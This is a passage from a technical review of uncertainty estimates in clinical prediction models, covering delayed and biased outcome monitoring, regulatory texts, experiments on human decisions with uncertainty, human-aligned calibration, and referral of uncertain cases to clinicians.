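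Outcomes may arrive too late for this. A hospital must wait at least a month to check a model of 30-day mortality, and a ward with ten usable outcomes a week needs 17 weeks to collect 170. In the meantime the hospital can watch for changes in the inputs, though this cannot reveal a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. It can also track an outcome that arrives sooner, or order early measurements for a random sample of patients. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* aims to avoid collecting any new labelled data, but any such approach has to assume something about how the relation between inputs and outcomes carries over.

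The available outcomes may also come from an unrepresentative set of patients. On the ward from the earlier examples, intervals of ±7.7 mg/L cover nearly all outcomes for stable patients and 80% for unstable ones, or 90% overall. If staff measure troughs in 20% of stable patients and 80% of unstable ones, the observed coverage is only 84%. Weighting each measured patient by the inverse of their chance of being measured (5 for stable patients, 1.25 for unstable ones) brings the estimate back to 90%. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being measured and the reasons for measuring are recorded. If a nurse orders a test because a patient looks unwell, and the record doesn't mention this, the weights will be wrong. Measuring a small random sample of all patients avoids the problem.

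Treatment can also change the outcome. If a network correctly predicts a trough of 24 mg/L and the doctor lowers the dose, the laboratory may measure 15 mg/L. Counting this as a miss would score a useful warning as an error. The hospital should therefore record which dose each prediction assumed and compare it only with outcomes at that dose. This comparison again needs weights, because doctors are more likely to leave the dose unchanged when the prediction is normal.

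### What official texts ask for

The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly require calibrated uncertainty in its articles on transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Their duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 13 requires instructions that state the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the performance for specific groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets people interpret the output correctly and disregard it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a declaration of the metrics used, which could include coverage but do not have to. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) main text on AI in medical devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It was still a draft in July 2026 and contains only non-binding recommendations, so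 it cannot require calibrated uncertainty either. According to the FDA, it is meant to recommend what manufacturers should document when they apply to sell a device, and to support the management of devices from design through to maintenance. The FDA's final guidance of August 2025, summarised by the National Law Review, covers plans for changing a device's AI after approval. A manufacturer might use such a plan to describe in advance how it will recompute intervals from new outcomes.

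## Whether people decide better when shown the uncertainty

Recomputing intervals from new outcomes can bring stated probabilities back in line with observed frequencies, but this only helps patients if the people who see the probabilities make better choices. We can compare their choices with those of a perfect user, who believes the stated probabilities and always picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

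### The choice of a perfect user

Suppose a network predicts a drug level of 80, and levels above 100 are dangerous. A precaution prevents the harm, and missing a danger is 20 times as bad as taking the precaution. The perfect user therefore takes the precaution whenever the probability of danger is above 1/20, or 5%, because doing nothing is then worse on average.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give the general formula. Let a be the advantage of waiting over acting when there is no danger, and b the advantage of acting over waiting when there is. The threshold is then

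c = a / (a + b).

In the example, a needless precaution costs 1, so a is 1. When the danger is real, the precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, so b is 19. The threshold is again 1/20.

If the network predicts a level of 80 and its errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the chance of a level above 100 is 2.3%, and the perfect user waits. If the standard deviation is 20, the chance is 15.9%, and the perfect user acts. A mistake in the stated uncertainty can therefore reverse the choice even when the point prediction is the same.

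| True standard deviation | Stated standard deviation | Choice | Average cost | Average cost of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Wait | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 20 | Act | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 20 | Act | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10 | Wait | 3.17 | 1.00 |

Overconfidence does about four times as much harm as excessive caution here, because the consequences of missing a danger are so serious. Many other errors in the stated uncertainty do no harm because they don't change the decision. The decision changes at a standard deviation of 12.2, so stating 14 instead of 18 makes no difference. For a patient with a predicted level of 40, even a standard deviation of 20 leaves the chance of danger at 0.1%.

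The perfect user therefore needs estimates that are calibrated among cases like this one, so that a stated 5% chance of exceeding the limit means roughly 5%. Good overall coverage doesn't ensure this. A clinician could act whenever the central 90% interval extends past 100, because only 5% of outcomes should exceed its upper end. But if all of the misses are above the interval, this rule tolerates a 10% chance of exceeding the limit.

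Calibration across a mixed group isn't enough either. Suppose the predicted level is 80 for everyone, but the standard deviation is 10 for half the patients and 20 for the other half. A stated 9.1% chance of danger for every patient is perfectly calibrated on average, and it leads the user to act for everyone, at a loss of 1 per patient. With separate probabilities for the two groups, the average loss falls to 0.73.

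If an uncertainty method gives every prediction the same standard deviation s, the perfect user acts when the prediction is above 100 − 1.645s, so the method only adds a fixed safety margin. A residual GP whose intervals are nearly equal in width offers little more than this.

### Numerical forecasts

Users may ignore the uncertainty, misread it or weigh it against what they already know. Experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people rely more on predictions that are more likely to be right, whether their final decisions are more accurate, and how much harm they avoid. More accurate decisions do not always prevent more harm, since a few serious mistakes can outweigh many minor successes.

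The most encouraging results come from weather forecasting. In Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, people used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads. This is close to the threshold problem above, with salt as the precaution and an icy road as the danger. People decided better when the forecasts included uncertainty, and forecast errors did less damage. In a later summary, *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, Joslyn (2021) writes that numbers such as "30% chance" help people tell when a precaution is necessary and increase trust. The benefits did not depend on higher education.

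More detail about uncertainty does not always lead to better decisions. In a 2006 road-salting experiment by Roulston and colleagues, participants earned more money when they saw a forecast with error bars than when they saw the forecast alone, but showing explicit probabilities did not increase their earnings further.

These results may not fully apply in hospitals. The participants were mostly lay people who had little information besides the forecast, whereas a clinician has also examined the patient.

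McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested numerical predictions from a statistical model. They asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents for apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each participant made a first estimate, saw the model's prediction and then gave a second estimate. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the prediction alone or with one of four curves:

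- a narrow Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $80
- a wide Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $250
- a lopsided curve, also with a standard deviation of $250
- a curve with two separate peaks and the same standard deviation.

How far participants should have moved towards the model's prediction depends on the width of the curve. Suppose a participant's own estimate has a typical error of $200, independent of the model's error. The best weighted average then lies 86% of the way from the participant's estimate to the model's prediction if the model's standard deviation is $80, but only 39% of the way if it is $250.

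Participants ended closest to the model's prediction when they saw the narrow curve, which is sensible. But those who saw any of the other curves also ended at least as close to the prediction as people who saw no uncertainty. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty can effectively persuade people to agree with a model. The evidence is weak, because the differences between the five groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.07) and the sizes of the revisions did not differ significantly.

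The experiment can't show whether the participants became more accurate, because the "true" rent used for the bonus payments was the model's own prediction, and the researchers drew the curves by hand instead of computing them from the model's errors. Agreeing with the model was not clearly a mistake either, because even when a curve has two equal peaks, the midpoint between them is as good a guess as any for keeping the average error small.

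The results suggest a risk for dosing. If clinicians treat any display of uncertainty as a sign of quality, a wide interval could make them rely more on a prediction they should trust less.

People who had lived in or near Cambridge made initial estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did and revised them less, but both groups ended up about equally far from the predictions. McGrath and colleagues describe this as an equalising effect on expertise. The effect would be harmful if the experts initially disagreed with the model because of information it lacked.

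### Confidence in two-way choices

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did measure accuracy, though for choices between two categories. They recruited 445 people online to judge from short descriptions whether someone had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. Participants got either no help, a model's prediction, or the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty.

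Showing participants the prediction alone raised their accuracy by roughly 1.15 standard deviations of their scores, if we convert the published test statistics. Adding the uncertainty raised it by about another 0.27, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence in their answers also tracked their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty.

A perfect user would not need the uncertainty in this task, because the two possible mistakes were equally bad and the participants had no information that the model lacked. The best strategy was to accept every prediction with a probability above 50%, whether it was 55% or 95%. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw only the predictions were more accurate than the model, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw the uncertainty. The gain may have come mainly from people overruling the model less often when it was right.

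The uncertainty estimates were also better than a real system could provide. Marusich and colleagues made small random changes to each case 100 times and recorded how the model's probabilities varied. They used the true answers to check that the estimates separated right predictions from wrong ones. They say the approach is not meant for real use, where nobody knows the answers in advance.

In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty either as a single value or as a distribution, and either on a needle gauge or as a plot of dots. Neither choice made a significant difference to accuracy. For simple tasks like these, the quality of the estimate may matter more than how it is displayed.

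### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction can give people a set of possible answers instead of a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these sets in a randomised trial with 450 lay people. One group had no help, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw conformal sets, which are larger when the model is less certain. The researchers gave the two kinds of set nearly the same coverage. The last two columns below give the gain in accuracy in standard deviations.

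| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Identifying emotions in online comments | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying names in sentences | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

People gave significantly better answers with the conformal sets than with the fixed sets in all three tasks. This is good evidence that people can use a set whose size varies with the model's uncertainty. However, the conformal sets were also smaller on average, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two differences. The benefits were largest when the set contained a single answer and so left the person very little to decide.

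People with conformal sets were still less accurate than the model alone on two of the tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, while the model's top answer was right 67% of the time. They never saw which answer the model ranked first, so the trial doesn't show whether seeing only that answer would have helped them more. On the photograph task, where people beat the model, each image stayed on screen for only 0.22 seconds.

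Participants knew how often the conformal sets contained the correct answer, and they chose an answer from the set about that often. On the emotion task, both figures were 92%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size make it clearer when to trust them. But matching the percentage leads to good decisions only if people choose an answer outside the set in the 8% of cases where the set is wrong. Someone without extra knowledge would do better to always choose from the set.

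Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared people who had to choose a label from the prediction set with people who could also choose one outside it. The 2,751 participants made about 194,000 judgements about images. Those restricted to the set were more accurate, so on average people overruled the sets when they should have followed them. The images showed everyday things, and a specialist with information the model lacks might overrule a set more successfully.

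*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the optimal use of a conformal set is not well defined. The perfect user in the drug example needs the probability that the level is above 100. A conformal interval from 60 to 102 with 90% coverage doesn't provide it, because the coverage is an average over many patients and the interval doesn't show how the probability is spread inside or outside it.

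Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which a tool offering sets of possible skin conditions improved the diagnoses of physicians and nurses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. The tool supplied the diagnoses as well as the uncertainty about them, so the improvement can't be credited to the uncertainty alone.

### Better on average, worse for some

A decision support system can improve average accuracy and still harm people who would have been safe without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system.

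Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. A system then makes her choose from a short set of diagnoses that includes the right one 95% of the time, whether or not she would have been right on her own. When the set includes the right diagnosis, she picks it 90% of the time. Of 1,000 patients, she now diagnoses 855 correctly instead of 800. But the set omits the right diagnosis for 50 patients, 40 of whom she would have diagnosed correctly on her own.

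The net gain of 55 therefore consists of 95 patients helped and 40 harmed. This count assumes that a smaller set that still contains the right answer never turns a doctor's right answer into a wrong one. The assumption seems reasonable, but nobody can verify it, because a doctor can't judge the same patient both with and without help under identical conditions.

A weaker assumption, which an experiment can test, is that smaller sets make right answers more likely on average. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the harm lies between two bounds under this assumption. In the example, the bounds are 40 and 230 patients per 1,000, which is a wide range.

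The method chooses set sizes that keep the estimated harm below a limit set by the user. In data from two earlier studies with human participants, settings with less harm could also give lower average accuracy. Larger sets leave out fewer right answers but narrow the choice less. A hospital has to decide how many new errors it will accept in exchange for the ones the system prevents, and it can't decide that from average accuracy alone.

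### When calibrated confidence misleads

The experiments on lay people mostly avoid a difficulty that experts face, which is how to combine a model's stated probability with their own judgement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that perfect calibration doesn't solve it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The decision and the outcome each have two possible values, and decisions are worth more when they match the outcome.
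2. The model's stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated on average.
3. The user has her own degree of concern, partly based on information that the model lacks. Danger is more common on average when her concern is higher.
4. A rational user who acts at one combination of concern and stated probability also acts when both are at least as high.

They prove that in some situations, every user who follows the fourth premise makes worse decisions than she could. Their proof starts from a three-by-three example, which we can fill with numbers close to those of the drug problem. The table gives the true chance of danger, and all six combinations are equally common.

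| Clinician's own concern | Model states 6.7% | Model states 9% | Model states 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | – | – |
| Medium | 2% | 16% | – |
| High | 16% | 2% | 16% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because the average danger in each column equals the stated probability. The clinician's concern is also informative, since the average danger rises from 2% to 9% to 11% down the rows. But when the stated probability is 9%, she should act if her concern is medium and wait if it is high, which no rational user, as the paper defines one, would do.

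With the earlier costs, the best such user acts in four of the six combinations, at an average cost of 0.80. Acting only where the danger is 16% would cost 0.70. (Strictly, the theorem requires the precaution to be worth slightly more when the danger is real, which hardly changes the numbers.)

This could happen if a harmless symptom raises both the model's stated probability and the clinician's concern. The two warnings would then look like strong evidence, although the risk is only 2%.

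The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. A user who knew the whole table would break the rule without being irrational. The argument applies to users who have to learn a good policy from experience, few of whom would learn to act less when they see more warning signs. The theorem also shows only that such situations exist, and they may be rare.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose human-aligned calibration as a remedy. It requires that if the user's concern and the model's probability are both at least as high in one case as in another, the true chance of danger is at least as high too. One way to achieve this is to record the user's concern first, then calibrate the model separately at each level of concern. In the table, the model would output 2% or 16%, whichever is correct for the combination. The clinician could then apply the 5% threshold and reach the lowest cost, 0.70.

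This requires held-out cases for every level of concern and a record of the clinician's opinion before she sees the prediction. The alignment also has to be accurate when mistakes are serious. If it is off by up to α, the proven upper limit on the extra loss in the drug example is 20.5α. With α at 5 percentage points, that limit is about 1, the same as the loss from taking the precaution.

The theory was tested on existing data from 471 participants across four tasks, including each participant's confidence before and after seeing a model's advice. People with advice always did better than people without it, but they beat the model only in the task with the best alignment, identifying cities in photographs. The paper advises caution because the tasks also differed in many other ways.

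*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Participants saw 21 of the cards, gave their own confidence, saw a calibrated probability and guessed again. The researchers varied how well the probability aligned with participants' confidence by biasing which cards they saw. When their initial guess was not the best one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

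However, the better-aligned groups also saw different selections of cards, so the quality of their private information differed too. The researchers controlled for this as far as possible by separating games according to whether the first guess was the best one. In a cleaner test, they kept the card selection the same and applied the proposed remedy to the model. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants reached the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The remedy therefore seems to help, but its measured benefit is small, and a card game gives little indication of how clinicians would respond.

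### Deliberately miscalibrated advice

If people don't use calibrated probabilities well, one could change the probabilities to suit them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite this puzzling result as a motivation for their theory.

Suppose, for example, that a clinician puts the chance of danger at 1%, while the model correctly estimates it at 8%. She has no useful private information, so she should adopt the model's estimate. Instead she averages it with her own and settles on 4.5%, just below the threshold for acting, so she wrongly waits. If the model had overestimated the chance at 15%, she would have settled on 8% and acted.

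The exaggeration only works for someone who discounts the advice by exactly that much. If another patient has a true chance of 4% and the first clinician's initial estimate is again 1%, the model has to output 7% for her to arrive at 4%. A colleague who trusts the model completely reads 7% and takes an unnecessary precaution. The first clinician may also come to trust the model more as she sees outcomes, and the exaggeration will then mislead her.

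Distorted probabilities cause other problems. Another doctor may read them in the patient's record, or a hospital may use them to plan its staffing, and both would take them literally. Monitoring also becomes harder, because the system must store the undistorted probabilities as well so that they can be compared with outcomes. An ethical objection is that clinicians would be taking responsibility for decisions based on numbers that the designers know to be false. If the clinicians found out, they might distrust accurate warnings too.

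Human-aligned calibration avoids most of these problems because it adapts the advice to the user but keeps it true. A hospital could also train its staff using the model's past predictions and their outcomes, which would address the underweighting directly.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can also use the uncertainty without asking anyone to interpret it. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) calls this a "reject option", in which the system handles the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. RED could be used to filter a classifier's cases in this way.

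Referral depends more on ranking than on calibration. On the ward from earlier examples, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 mg/L for the stable half of the patients and 6 mg/L for the unstable half. If an error above 8 mg/L counts as serious, 1,000 predictions contain about 91 serious errors, almost all for unstable patients. The table shows how many of these errors reach a reviewer.

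| Share of cases referred | Serious errors referred if the uncertainty separates the groups | Serious errors referred if every interval has the same width |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 9 |
| 20% | 36 | 18 |
| 50% | 91 | 46 |

Intervals of equal width are no better than random selection for choosing which cases to review. Even with perfect separation of the two groups, a hospital that can review only 20% of cases misses more than half of the serious errors. The reviewer also has to recognise the errors. If she corrects 70% of those she sees, reviewing 200 cases prevents about 26 errors.

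The number of cases people must review can change when the population does. The sepsis model's share of ambiguous answers rose from 29% to 39% at other hospitals, so a hospital that referred all of them would have had about a third more cases to review than planned. In the engineering benchmark, the reweighted method gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases under the hard shift, and a person would have had to review all of these.

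The error rate among cases that nobody reviews is also higher than the average coverage implies. A set containing both "survives" and "dies" can't be wrong, so if the sepsis model never returned an empty set, all its misses at the other hospitals were single answers. Coverage there was 88.2%, so 11.8% of all patients had a wrong single answer. That is about 19% of the patients whom the hospital would not have referred, who made up 61% of the total.

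Confident mistakes are the main danger of referring only a model's ambiguous answers to a doctor. The kidney-disease model that was wrong about most hospital patients never gave an ambiguous answer, so this rule would have referred none of them. A clinician who saw the model's answers would at least have had a chance to disagree. A hospital can reduce this risk by also reviewing a small random sample of the confident cases and automatically referring the kinds of patients that the training data excluded.

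Showing the reviewer the predictive distribution may help her, but participants in the rent experiment moved towards the model's prediction even when the distribution around it was wide. A clinician who did the same with referred cases would give weight to the prediction where it is least reliable. Asking her to record her own estimate before she sees the model's would preserve her independent judgement and supply the data that human-aligned calibration requires.
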